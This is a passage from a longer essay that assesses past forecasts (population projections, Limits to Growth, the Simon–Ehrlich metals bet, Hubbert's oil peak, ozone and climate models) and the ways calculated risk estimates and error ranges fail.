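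According to a note on PaperbackSwap, a book-trading site, Ehrlich later conceded that he had underestimated the new crops. He also said that famines had been less serious partly because birth rates fell, as his book had urged. That would make his warning a self-defeating forecast. But the population in 1980 was within 1% of what the UN had expected when he wrote, so lower birth rates can't explain why the famines he predicted for the 1970s didn't happen. He had also ruled out this defence by writing that people would starve "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now".

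### How the United Nations counted forwards

The UN's demographers started from the ages of people who were already alive. As the United Nations' *World Population Prospects as Assessed in 1963* (1966) explains, they divided each population by sex and into five-year age groups. If $N_x(t)$ is the number of people in the group that starts at age $x$, and $s_x$ is the share of them who will live another five years, then

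$$N_{x+5}(t+5) = s_x N_x(t).$$

Forecasters calculated births by multiplying the number of women in each age group by an assumed birth rate for that age. The surviving babies became the new group aged 0–4, and they repeated the calculation. For example, if 99% of ten million women aged 20–24 survive, there will be 9.9 million women aged 25–29 five years later. If they have one child each during those five years, they add about ten million births.

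In 1963 the demographers generally assumed that life expectancy would rise by half a year every year until it reached 73.9. They were much less sure when birth rates in poor countries would fall, and called their assumptions about the timing speculative. Their low and high projections of world population in 2000 were 5.4 and 7.0 billion.

The table compares the medium projections from the United Nations' *World Population Totals for 1980* with two estimates of the actual population in 2000. One is the UN's figure from 1998, and the other is from *World Population (2024 and historical)* (2024).

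| Year of projection | Forecast for 2000 | Error if the true figure was 6.06 billion | Error if it was 6.17 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 6.28 billion | +3.6% | +1.8% |
| 1963 | 6.13 billion | +1.2% | −0.7% |
| 1968 | 6.49 billion | +7.1% | +5.2% |

These forecasts were very good, partly through luck. The 1963 projection was too low for East Asia (1.29 billion people, when there were about 1.5 billion) and too high for Latin America (638 million, when there were about 520 million). Such errors partly cancel in the world total. The National Academies' *The Accuracy of Past Projections* found that later projections for single countries were off by 17% on average after 30 years.

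More detailed projections weren't always more accurate. The UN's 1968 projection was its first built country by country, and it had the largest error of the three. *The Accuracy of Population Projections* (Stoto 1984) found that simple techniques had forecast total population better than complex ones.

But fitting a curve to total population could go badly wrong. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to past population in which growth keeps speeding up. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) gives the general form as a constant divided by a power of the time remaining until a "doomsday", when population would become infinite. Von Foerster jokingly put doomsday on Friday 13 November 2026. His curve gives about 7 billion people for 2000, which is not far off, but more than 25 billion for 2020, when there were fewer than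 8 billion. He knew the trend had to break before doomsday, but he could not use the equation to predict when.

The UN projection also differed from Ehrlich's forecast on deaths. In the medium variant of 1963, the world's death rate fell from 14.4 per 1,000 people in the late 1960s to 10.7 in the late 1980s. The demographers assumed continued economic progress and did not calculate whether there would be enough food. They left out wars and other disasters, as well as inventions that might greatly increase food production. Some experts doubted that the poorest regions could support so many people, but the demographers thought that a projection meant for planning should not assume failure. If Ehrlich had been right about food, the projection would have been wrong, and the demographers could not have foreseen the error from its arithmetic.

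### The Limits to Growth

A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built World3, a computer model that included food, industry and resources and extended an earlier model by the engineer Jay Forrester. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues described the results in *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report for the Club of Rome, a group of industrialists and scientists.

World3 tracks *stocks*, quantities that build up or run down over time. The main ones are population, industrial capital, farmland, non-renewable resources and pollution. They are connected by feedback loops, some of which drive growth, because more people have more children and more factories can build more factories. Other loops hold growth back. *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* (2018) describes one in which industrial output raises pollution, which reduces food production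 and so slows population growth.

In the "standard run", the team assumed that the world would keep developing largely as it had. Population, food and industry grow until shrinking resources force industry to slow down, as *Gompertz and Verhulst frameworks for growth and decay description* (2011) summarises it. Population keeps growing for some time after industry peaks, then falls as deaths rise from a lack of food and medical care.

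An example shows why industry shrinks instead of levelling off. Suppose investment adds 12% a year to industrial capital and wear removes 7%, so capital grows by 5%. As the best ores run out, companies need more machines to extract each tonne. Once mining uses half of all capital, the other half produces only enough for 6% investment. That is less than the 7% lost to wear, so capital starts to shrink.

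Delays cause the overshoot. If something grows at a rate $g$ and keeps growing for $\tau$ years after passing a sustainable level, it reaches $e^{g\tau}$ times that level. At 2% a year and a delay of 20 years, it ends up 49% above the limit. If the excess also damages the land or uses up the resources, the limit falls in the meantime.

The team then changed the assumptions. With twice the resources, industry grew for longer, and pollution caused the collapse instead. Better technology delayed the decline. Growth ended without a collapse only in runs where people deliberately limited both population and industrial capital. Doubling such an important number did not change the conclusion, which therefore came largely from a verbal argument about growth, limits and delays. The computer calculated the consequences of that argument.

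The collapse in World3 depended on what the team assumed about technology. In *Models of Doom* (1973), Cole, Freeman and colleagues at the University of Sussex added steady improvements in resource supply and pollution control, and found that these could postpone the collapse indefinitely. The economist William Nordhaus (1973) criticized Forrester's earlier model in an article subtitled "Measurement Without Data". Forrester had not fitted his equations to evidence, and birth rates in his model rose with living standards, although richer countries have lower birth rates. His model also had no prices, so rising prices could not lead people to use less of a scarce material or switch to another. World3 treated birth rates more realistically but also lacked market prices.

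Defenders could reply that the Sussex group had assumed its conclusion, because an improvement that compounds forever will eventually exceed any fixed limit. That is true, but both results depend on an assumption about invention that neither side could prove. Ascher's point that core assumptions matter more than technique applies here.

The copper figures in *The Limits to Growth* illustrate the dispute. If known reserves would last $S$ years at the current rate of use, and use grows at a rate $g$, they will last

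$$T = \frac{\ln(1+gS)}{g}$$

years. The book gave copper reserves 36 years at constant use and assumed growth of 4.6% a year, which makes 21 years. Five times as much copper would last only 48. Since then, miners have extracted more than twice the reserves known in 1970, and the reserves known today are about three times as large as they were then. Companies found new deposits and learned to use poorer ore, while copper use grew only about half as fast as the book had assumed. The formula was correct, but neither $S$ nor $g$ was a fixed fact about the world.

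### Does World3 fit the data?

Several researchers have compared World3 with later events. Graham Turner found in 2008 that 30 years of data matched the standard run well. *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) compared newer data with four scenarios. The closest matches were the scenario with doubled resources, which ends in collapse, and the one with rapid technological progress, which ends in a milder decline. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel et al., 2023) adjusted the model's inputs to fit the data better. The adjusted model still predicts collapse, but most of the peaks are higher and come a few years later.

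None of these comparisons tests the predicted collapse. Population and industry grow in all of the scenarios until early this century, so a good fit mostly confirms that they did grow. The two scenarios that best matched Herrington's data lead to quite different futures, just as the early vCJD cases fitted both a small epidemic and an enormous one. Nebel's group fitted the model to the data, so a close match is to be expected.

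The predicted turning point is now due, but there is little sign of it. *A New Calculation of Global Trends* compares world motor vehicle production with the industrial curve from Nebel's group. The curve shows a large slump by 2025, but vehicle production did not fall with it. Vehicles are only one product, but the world economy also grew by about 3% in 2025. This is evidence against the predicted date, but weaker evidence against a decline that starts some years later.

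Population should provide a clearer test. In the standard run, population starts to fall in the mid-2030s, according to Resilience, an environmental website. In the UN's 2022 projection, it peaks at about 10.4 billion in the mid-2080s. By the 2040s it should be obvious if either forecast is badly wrong.

### The bet on five metals

The economist Julian Simon disagreed with forecasts of scarcity. He argued that a shortage of a material raises its price, which gives people a reason to find more of it, use less of it or replace it, and that they usually end up better supplied than before. Ehrlich had said he would bet at even odds that England would not exist in 2000. Simon offered him a more practical bet, on whether raw materials would become more expensive.

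Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. On paper, they bought $200 worth of each on 29 September 1980. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 ten years later, adjusted for inflation, Simon would pay them the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's group would pay Simon. The world's population grew by more than 800 million in those ten years, but all five metals became cheaper in real terms, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

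Ehrlich and Simon had used verbal arguments to make opposite predictions, and Simon's was right. But ten years of metal prices is a small test. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, repeated the bet for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61 of the 99. The 1980s were among his 15 worst periods. Prices also depend on recessions, wars and cartels. The price of tin fell by more than half, partly because an international agreement that had propped it up collapsed in 1985.

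Those 99 periods overlap heavily, so they contain only about ten separate decades. Kiel and her colleagues cite an earlier check of ten separate decades, which found that Simon would have won five by large margins and would also have won a bet on the whole century. A basket with equal sums in each metal slightly favours the buyer, because if one metal doubles in price and another halves, the basket gains 25%. The longer record therefore supports Simon's claim that metals did not become steadily scarcer, but not his confidence about any particular decade.

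### Hubbert's curve

M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, made a more successful forecast of scarcity. Hubbert (1956), in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, reasoned that production of a finite resource must start at zero and eventually return to zero. If $P(t)$ is production per year, the area under the curve is the total amount that people will ever extract:

$$\int_0^\infty P(t)\,dt = Q.$$

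Hubbert estimated $Q$, the total amount of crude oil the United States would ever produce, at 150 billion barrels. Producers had already pumped about 52.5 billion and were pumping 2.4 billion a year, a rate that was still rising. If the decline mirrors the rise, production peaks when half the total has been pumped. That left 22.5 billion barrels before the halfway point of 75 billion, which would take between eight and nine years at the rising rate. Hubbert placed the peak at about 1965. Raising the total by 50 billion barrels would move the halfway point by only 25 billion, and for that case he placed the peak at about 1970.

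American oil production peaked in 1970. The Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away* puts the peak at 3.5 billion barrels a year, compared with 3 billion on Hubbert's higher curve. By 2008 output had fallen by about half, to 1.8 billion. Companies then combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks rock with high-pressure fluid, to produce large amounts of oil from shale. Production passed the 1970 peak in 2018 and reached 4.5 billion barrels in 2019, more than six times the figure for that year on Hubbert's higher curve. He had also expected world production to peak in about 2000, but it was still growing in 2018.

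Hubbert's paper included a case in which oil production peaked again after a long decline. Production in Illinois had peaked early in the century and then fallen for 25 years. In 1937 prospectors started using seismographs to find oil under the glacial soil, and a second, much higher peak followed. Hubbert expected a third cycle there, but he drew a curve with a single peak for the whole country.

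Hubbert's higher curve correctly predicted the date of the peak and the direction of production for almost 40 years afterwards, so Deming goes too far in concluding that the method never had any predictive value. Hubbert's critic Richard Gonzalez, who thought in 1957 that 300 billion barrels was a reasonable total, was closer about the amount of oil. (Producers had pumped 239 billion by 2021.) But his larger total would not have prepared anyone for the long decline. Hubbert had based his reserve estimates on the extraction methods of his time, so his forecast was conditional on those methods, and it failed when they changed.

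### Why people were easier to forecast than oil

The UN's demographers did well largely because populations change slowly. Most people alive in any year will still be alive 30 years later, so demographers can count them in advance. They did worse at projecting births and migration, which they couldn't count in advance. The National Academies found that projections for people aged roughly 15 to 64 were within 2% for the world's major regions. In Europe and North America, however, 15-year projections had 12% too many children under five, none of whom had been born at the time of the forecast. Migration can change within months, and the projections got its direction right in only 60% of cases.

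The accuracy of these forecasts depended more on what they predicted than on whether they used a model. Supplies of food, copper and oil can change much faster than a population, because shortages and high prices give people a reason to increase them. Ehrlich, Hubbert and the Limits team all underestimated this, though Ehrlich made a verbal argument, Hubbert fitted a curve and the Limits team used a system of equations.

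Ehrlich did better with slow physical trends. After losing the bet, he and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon another, on 15 trends between 1994 and 2004 that included carbon dioxide in the air, global temperature and cropland per person. Simon refused because he thought the trends did not measure human welfare. He would have lost on 11 of them. Some of those losses would not have counted against Simon's theory, since farmers who get more from each field need less cropland per person.

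Simon's argument also has limits. A high price gives people a reason to look for a substitute, but they may not find one quickly. After the price shock of 1973, American oil production fell for most of the next 35 years before shale reversed the decline. And when a company can release a gas into the air for free, no price rises to reflect the damage.

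## How well did models predict ozone loss and global warming?

In the 20th century, scientists used models to predict that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. They also predicted that carbon dioxide from burning fuel would warm the climate. They got the direction of both changes right before the effects were obvious. The ozone models missed the largest loss, over Antarctica. The climate models predicted average warming well enough that people sceptical of warnings about AI now cite them as the standard those warnings should meet.

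### Chlorine in the stratosphere

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland asked where CFCs go after people release them. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up into the stratosphere, which begins at a height of about 12 km. There, ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃), then loses it to a free oxygen atom:

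$$\text{Cl} + \text{O}_3 \to \text{ClO} + \text{O}_2, \qquad \text{ClO} + \text{O} \to \text{Cl} + \text{O}_2.$$

The chlorine is unchanged after destroying ozone and can destroy more. In the talk *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, Albritton, an atmospheric scientist who advised the diplomats negotiating limits on CFCs, says one chlorine fragment can destroy up to 10,000 ozone molecules. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and harms crops.

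The mechanism alone doesn't show how much ozone will disappear. The US National Academy of Sciences published four estimates of the eventual global loss if people kept releasing CFCs:

| Year of report | Eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5% |
| 1979 | 16.5% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

Accounts of the chemists' own early estimate differ. Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992) gives 7–13% over a century, and the Los Angeles Times' *Studies Renew Anxiety About Fading Ozone* (1986) gives 20–30%. When the Academy doubled its figure in 1979, a British government report rightly doubted such estimates, saying that scientists understood too little about ozone loss (Jacobs, *New assessments of ozone depletion*, 1980).

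Predictions of ozone loss changed mostly because the chemistry in the models changed, not because of new assumptions about emissions. *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes* (Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues), part of a 1985 international assessment, describes a calculation that the Lawrence Livermore laboratory repeated almost every year, always assuming that CFC releases would continue at the 1974 rate. The calculated loss was 14% in 1975, 7% in 1977, 19% in 1979, 5% in 1981, 4% in 1984 and 7% in 1985.

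Predictions of ozone loss depended heavily on hydroxyl, a reactive molecule that few people had measured at the relevant height. Hydroxyl frees chlorine from a harmless compound, but it also binds nitrogen dioxide, which destroys ozone too. So whenever new laboratory measurements raised the calculated amount of hydroxyl, models predicted more ozone loss from CFCs and less from supersonic aircraft, whose exhaust contains nitrogen oxides. The calculated effect of a large fleet of such aircraft went from a 10% loss of ozone in 1974 to a 4% gain in 1978, then to a 7% loss in 1981.

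Modellers tried to measure their uncertainty. Two of them at NASA's Goddard centre ran a model 329 times, drawing the reaction rates at random from their plausible ranges each time. The average predicted ozone loss was 6.2%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points, so losses within one standard deviation of the average ranged from under 1% to nearly 12%. But Johnston and colleagues warned that a model might also lack reactions "because no one has thought of them yet". Varying the known rates can't reveal a missing reaction, just as better data on pumps can't reveal a missing branch in a reactor's event tree.

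By 1984 the low estimates had made CFCs look like a minor problem. Rowland told the Los Angeles Times that manufacturers used the estimates to justify continued production. Donald Wuebbles, who ran the Livermore model, said the public had fallen into "a false sense of security". He also thought it silly to assume constant emissions, because production had grown by about 10% in each of the previous three years.

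### The hole over Antarctica

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported a large springtime loss of ozone above their station at Halley Bay. *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*, by Solomon, Garcia and colleagues, reports that spring ozone in the early 1980s was about 30% lower than before the mid-1970s. In October 1985 it was as much as 45% lower in some places than in the 1960s. Nearly all the models had implied a global loss of about half a percent by then, too small to detect.

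An American satellite had also been recording the hole. According to a history published by NASA (2023), the agency's scientists took the low readings for instrument errors because they trusted models that predicted a gradual loss. Farman had distrusted his own readings at first. He later wrote to the NASA team to ask whether they were seeing the same thing, but got no reply. As with the inspections of the Shuttle's O-rings, people could use the measurements to find errors in a model only if they believed them.

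The models lacked a reaction that takes place on ice. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is normally held in two compounds that do not destroy ozone, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. As gases, they hardly react with each other. But in the Antarctic winter, the stratosphere gets colder than about −78°C and thin clouds form. The two compounds react on the surface of the cloud particles and release chlorine gas. When the sun returns in spring, its light splits the gas into chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone within weeks. People had watched these clouds for over a century and considered them beautiful but fairly unimportant, according to Physics Today's *Polar Stratospheric Clouds and the Ozone Hole* (1991).

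Some scientists blamed unusual winds instead. In August and September 1987, NASA flew a converted spy plane into the hole at a height of about 20 km. Its instruments measured less ozone where there was more chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the equations above), which was very strong evidence that chlorine was the cause.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which would halve CFC production by the end of the century, before the expedition's leaders finished analysing their results. Albritton says that nobody presented the hole as a reason for the treaty, because scientists had not yet agreed on its cause. The diplomats relied on the models, which implied an ozone loss of about 10% within 75 years if emissions kept growing by 3% a year. According to NASA's history, the hole was still very much on their minds.

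Molina and Rowland were right about the direction and cause of the change in ozone, but the models were badly wrong about its size, speed and location. They also put the greatest loss at the wrong altitude. In one Livermore calculation with a lot of added chlorine, ozone fell by 69% at 40 km and rose by 4% at 20 km, but the Antarctic loss was worst below about 20 km. The models did better outside the polar regions, though they still seem to have underestimated the loss. They implied a 4% loss at the latitude of Philadelphia within 75 years if emissions stopped growing. By the late 1990s, northern mid-latitudes had already lost about 5% in winter and spring and 3% in summer and autumn, according to the environmental website GDRC.

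We can't check the 10% forecast because later agreements tightened the treaty until it banned almost all CFC production. The forecast is a good example of a self-defeating prediction. Unlike the Y2K warnings, it came with direct measurements of harm already under way.

### Scoring climate projections

A climate projection has two parts. Someone assumes what people will emit, and a model calculates how the climate will respond. The link between them is *radiative forcing*, the change in the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.7. If forcing grows steadily, warming is roughly proportional to it:

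$$\Delta T \approx R\,\frac{\Delta F}{3.7},$$

where $\Delta T$ is the warming, $\Delta F$ is the added forcing and $R$ is the warming for doubled carbon dioxide. For example, if forcing grows by 0.4 watts per decade and the world warms by 0.2°C, $R$ is 1.85°C. A model can have the right $R$ and still give the wrong temperature because somebody guessed emissions badly.

In the most thorough test, *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues searched for every early paper that gave both future temperatures and the carbon dioxide levels used to project them. They found 14 projections in 11 papers from 1970 to 1993, and added three from the first reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. They compared each projection with measured temperatures from its publication until 2017, or until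 the projection ended, if that was earlier. A projection passed if its difference from the measurements was consistent with zero at 95% confidence.

Ten of the 17 projections passed on temperature alone. Four gave too much warming and three too little. Fourteen passed when Hausfather and colleagues compared the response $R$ instead, which removes the effect of errors in the assumed emissions.

The improvement from 10 to 14 is less impressive than it sounds because the second test is easier to pass. Uncertainty about past forcing widens its margins of error. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no change. The average was 0.69 on both tests, so correcting for emissions helped some projections and hurt others. One projection from 1970 scored 0.91 on temperature but only 0.41 on response. Its temperature score was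 high because two errors roughly cancelled. Like several others from that decade, the projection came from a model that ignored the heat the deep ocean absorbs, which made the response too strong. It also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak.

The early projections are still remarkable because scientists in the early 1970s thought the world had been cooling for decades. Extrapolating that trend would have predicted further cooling, so only a model based on physics could have given a good estimate. For projections made after 1990, a "no change" baseline is too easy to beat, since extrapolating the recent warming would also have worked well.

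### Hansen's three scenarios

In June 1988 James Hansen of NASA told the US Senate that global warming had begun. He and his colleagues published projections that year for three possible levels of emissions. Hausfather and colleagues scored them over 1988–2017:

| Scenario | Assumed emissions | Growth in forcing | Projected warming | Skill, temperature | Skill, response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
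| A | Deliberately on the high side | 97% too fast | Too much | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| B | "Perhaps the most plausible" | 27% too fast | About 54% too much | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| C | Drastic cuts | Almost none after 2000 | Too little | 0.66 | 0.28 |

Scenario B projected 1.54 times the warming that occurred, and its forcing grew 1.27 times as fast as the actual forcing. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model's climate also responded about 21% too strongly, and emissions account for a little over half of the error. The measurements are uncertain enough that the 21% could be chance, which is why B passed the second test. Hansen's model would eventually warm by 4.2°C if carbon dioxide doubled, whereas the IPCC's best estimate is now 3°C.

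The extra forcing in scenario B came mainly from methane and from halocarbons, the family of gases that includes CFCs. Governments had agreed to cut CFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases, months before Hansen's forecast. The forecast was therefore too high partly because governments acted on the warning about ozone.

In 2018, Patrick Michaels and Ryan Maue wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that the world had warmed much less than Hansen projected. They were right about scenarios A and B. Hansen's defenders can reply that his forecast was conditional and that he published the conditions in advance. Anyone can therefore check the model's temperature response separately from those conditions, and it holds up fairly well. But a senator who took scenario B as a plain temperature forecast would have expected about 50% more warming than occurred. Scenario C matched observed temperatures best,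 although it assumed emissions cuts that never happened.

### What Exxon's scientists expected

The dispute over bird flu research suggested that people may build models to support what they already want, and the oil company Exxon had good reason to hope that warming would be small.

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) collected the projections that ExxonMobil's scientists recorded between 1977 and 2003. Depending on the scoring method, 63–83% of them were consistent with later temperatures, and they were at least as skilful as those of academic and government scientists. The company's scientists also rejected the idea of a coming ice age and correctly predicted roughly when human-caused warming would become detectable. According to Supran, quoted in the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number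 on what Exxon knew* (2023), the company publicly exaggerated the uncertainties and criticised climate models.

This isn't an independent test of the physics, because some of the company's graphs came from outside models and the rest relied on the same science. But it is evidence against the suspicion that the projections were high because the modellers wanted them to be.

### Were the models tuned to the past?

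A climate model can't simulate every cloud, so modellers use simplified formulas with adjustable numbers. Critics object that a good match with the past proves little, because modellers adjust these numbers until the model reproduces it. The same objection applied to the recalibrated version of World3. Hausfather and colleagues accept that such matches are not always independent of the tuning, so they scored each model only on the years after its publication, when temperatures were not yet available to tune it.

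RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, concludes that this success should raise our confidence that current models are right "for mostly the right reasons". That seems fair for the basic physics but less so for any particular new model. The old models are obsolete, and several of the latest ones are more detailed but no more accurate. They predict such strong warming that the IPCC, in its 2021 report, used other evidence to narrow the range of projections instead of simply averaging the models.

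Recent years have been a harder test of the models. In 2023 the world was about 0.2°C warmer than forecasters had expected at the start of the year. 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C above the late 19th century, and 2025 was slightly cooler. These temperatures lie within the range of the models' long-term projections, but that range is wide, and a few hot years are too few to show whether warming is speeding up more than the models project.

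Average temperature was easier to forecast than ozone for several reasons. Physicists can measure in a laboratory how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and they have measured the amount in the air continuously since 1958. New temperature data arrive every month, so a large error would show up eventually. Warming is also close to proportional to the forcing, so a moderate error in the forcing produces only a moderate error in the warming. The ozone models, by contrast, had to include about 240 reactions, many of them poorly measured. The clouds that cause the ozone hole also form only below a certain temperature, so a small step past that threshold can change the result completely.

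### Ice, regions and money

Ice sheets may also have thresholds, and they have been the weakest part of sea-level forecasts. In 2025 Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues checked the IPCC's projection from the mid-1990s against three decades of satellite measurements. The IPCC had projected a most likely rise of 8 cm, and the actual rise was 9 cm, according to heise online's *Climate change*. But the projection had underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by about 2 cm. Since the total was only 1 cm too low, it must have overestimated the other contributions by about 1 cm. Greenland alone added nearly 2 cm, according to *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, a university press release (Plaisance, 2025).

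A 2 cm error has mattered little so far, but ice sheets could contribute much more later this century. With very high emissions, the IPCC considers a rise of roughly 0.6 to 1 metre likely by 2100, but it can't rule out almost 2 metres if ice sheets break up quickly. The IPCC's *Global mean sea level rise relative to 1900* shows that possibility as a separate dashed curve because scientists have low confidence in projections of the processes involved. The good forecasts of the past thirty years were mostly of warming water and melting glaciers, so they provide little evidence of how well models can predict an ice sheet collapse, which hasn't started.

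Regional forecasts have a mixed record. Camargo's *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations* found that measurements fell within the projected 90% range across 96% of the ocean's area. That is encouraging, but the comparison covered only about 15 years and required filtering out natural variation first. Models have done worse on temperature patterns. Most simulate clear warming of the eastern tropical Pacific since about 1980, but its surface cooled slightly. The error hardly affects the global average, but it matters to farmers because that part of the ocean influences rainfall across several continents.

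Estimates of economic damage are much less reliable than forecasts of ozone loss or warming. In 2016 William Nordhaus, the economist who had criticised Forrester's model for lacking data, put the damage from 3°C of warming at about 2% of world income. In 2024 three researchers at the Potsdam Institute projected a loss of 19% by the middle of the century, and of about 60% by 2100 with high emissions. Other economists then found that much of the result came from faulty data for Uzbekistan. Without that country, the projected loss for 2100 fell from 62% to 23%. The researchers retracted their paper in December 2025. The critics found the error by checking the data, which was much easier than comparing the forecast with events would have been, because nobody can observe what the world would have earned without the warming.

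## Under what conditions does each kind of forecast fail?

The Potsdam researchers gave an error range for their estimate of climate damage, but the range couldn't account for data faults they didn't know about. Most calculated risks have the same gap, because they are valid only if the calculation is right, and careful people publish wrong calculations fairly often. Verbal arguments more often fail because a vivid story or a loosely defined word hides a weak step. How much these faults matter depends partly on the subject, and especially on how soon somebody can compare the forecast with events.

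### When the calculation may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put the problem into a formula. Let $q$ be the chance that an argument about the risk of a catastrophe is flawed. If the risk is $r_{\text{sound}}$ when the argument is sound and $r_{\text{flawed}}$ when it is flawed, the total risk is

$$r = (1-q)\,r_{\text{sound}} + q\,r_{\text{flawed}}.$$

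A risk report estimates only the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that chance is one in a billion, but the argument has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, while the case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and more precise inputs to the report's calculation would hardly change it.

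This correction matters only for very low estimates. With the same chance of a flaw, a calculated risk of 10% becomes 9.99%. But anyone who states an extremely low risk is claiming to be almost incapable of error. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, spoke of a chance below $10^{-40}$ that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. Nobody can be that sure of their own reasoning. Tiny probabilities are believable for lotteries, because people know exactly how the draw works and have watched it many times.

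Serious flaws are common enough to matter. Journals retract only about six in 100,000 biomedical papers, but Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. The flaw can be in the theory, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it. It can be in the model, as when the Castle Bravo calculation left out a lithium reaction. It can also be a simple mistake, as when a mix-up between imperial and metric units led NASA to lose a Mars probe in 1999.

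An earlier collider shows how hard such flaws are to spot. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York state, physicists put the chance that it would create "strange matter" that could convert the whole Earth below two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. They did make a mistake. They relied on the survival of planets and stars that cosmic rays have bombarded for billions of years, but people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, five years after the collider started running. They corrected the argument and got a risk below one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original limit.

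The formula's weak spot is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give it. If it is one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the total in the example falls back to one in a billion. The chance can be very low for a harmless act, such as dropping a pencil, even if the proof that it is safe is flawed. The value has to come from what people would have believed without the calculation, and that usually depends on a verbal argument about whether any plausible mechanism exists. The formula is therefore a very good reason to distrust an estimate of one in a billion, but it is not evidence that the risk is one in a million.

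Forecasters can reduce the problem by adding arguments that don't depend on the first. Mangano and Steven Giddings did this in their written study of black holes at the LHC. They argued that any black holes would evaporate, and that if some lasted, they would probably keep an electric charge. In that case, cosmic rays would long ago have made similar black holes that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. Even if those arguments were wrong, any black hole able to destroy the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Three arguments that each have a one in 100 chance of failing would all fail one time in a million, but only if they are independent. A mistake in the physics these arguments share could make them all fail, just as one fault can disable all of a reactor's backup pumps.

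### Error ranges that are too narrow

Forecasters who state a range usually make it too narrow. This happens even in physics, where people can check a range by repeating the measurement. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, compared published error ranges with later values. For 306 estimates of particle properties, the later value fell outside the range 7% of the time, when it should have done so only 2% of the time. In seven smaller sets of measurements, the share outside the range was between 7% and 57%.

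*An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis* (Shlyakhter, 1994) compared old measurements in particle and nuclear physics with newer, much more precise ones. Between 15% and 30% of the old values were off by more than two standard errors, compared with the 5% expected if the stated errors had been right and had followed the usual bell curve. About 5% were off by more than four standard errors, roughly 700 times the expected share. One of the old values, the accepted mass of the electron in 1961, was off by 3.3 standard errors.

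Scientists still underestimate the errors in their measurements. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) compared 41,000 measurements from medicine, physics and other fields. Fewer than one in a million comparisons of the same quantity should show a difference of more than five standard errors, but 2% did in medicine and 3.3% in nuclear physics. The figure was 12% when separate laboratories measured the same thing without knowing each other's results. Scientists can't allow for an error if they haven't thought of its cause. For five years, physicists at an earlier collider in Geneva didn't realise that electric current leaking from a nearby railway was disturbing their magnets.

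Forecasts have done worse than measurements. Shlyakhter ran the same test on the UN's 1973 projections of population in 1985, for 114 countries, and on American projections of energy use and production in 1990. The curves he fitted imply that a 95% range should be about twice as wide as the bell curve suggests for physical measurements, and about four times as wide for these forecasts. He had to guess how often the UN meant its high and low projections to contain the truth, and chose 68%. If the UN meant them to do so more often, it was even more overconfident. (Errors like these partly cancelled in the UN's good forecasts of world population.)

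The energy forecasters' calibration did not improve as the target date approached. Their 1987 projections for 1990 had somewhat smaller errors than their 1983 projections, but they had also narrowed their ranges, so the actual values fell far outside them about as often. Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues (1994) found in *Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data* that ranges with hard limits performed worst, because any value outside them has zero probability.

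Shlyakhter suggested widening the ranges in new forecasts by as much as past ranges had proved too narrow. This is sensible for next year's energy forecast, but a technology that nobody has built has no past forecasts to use.

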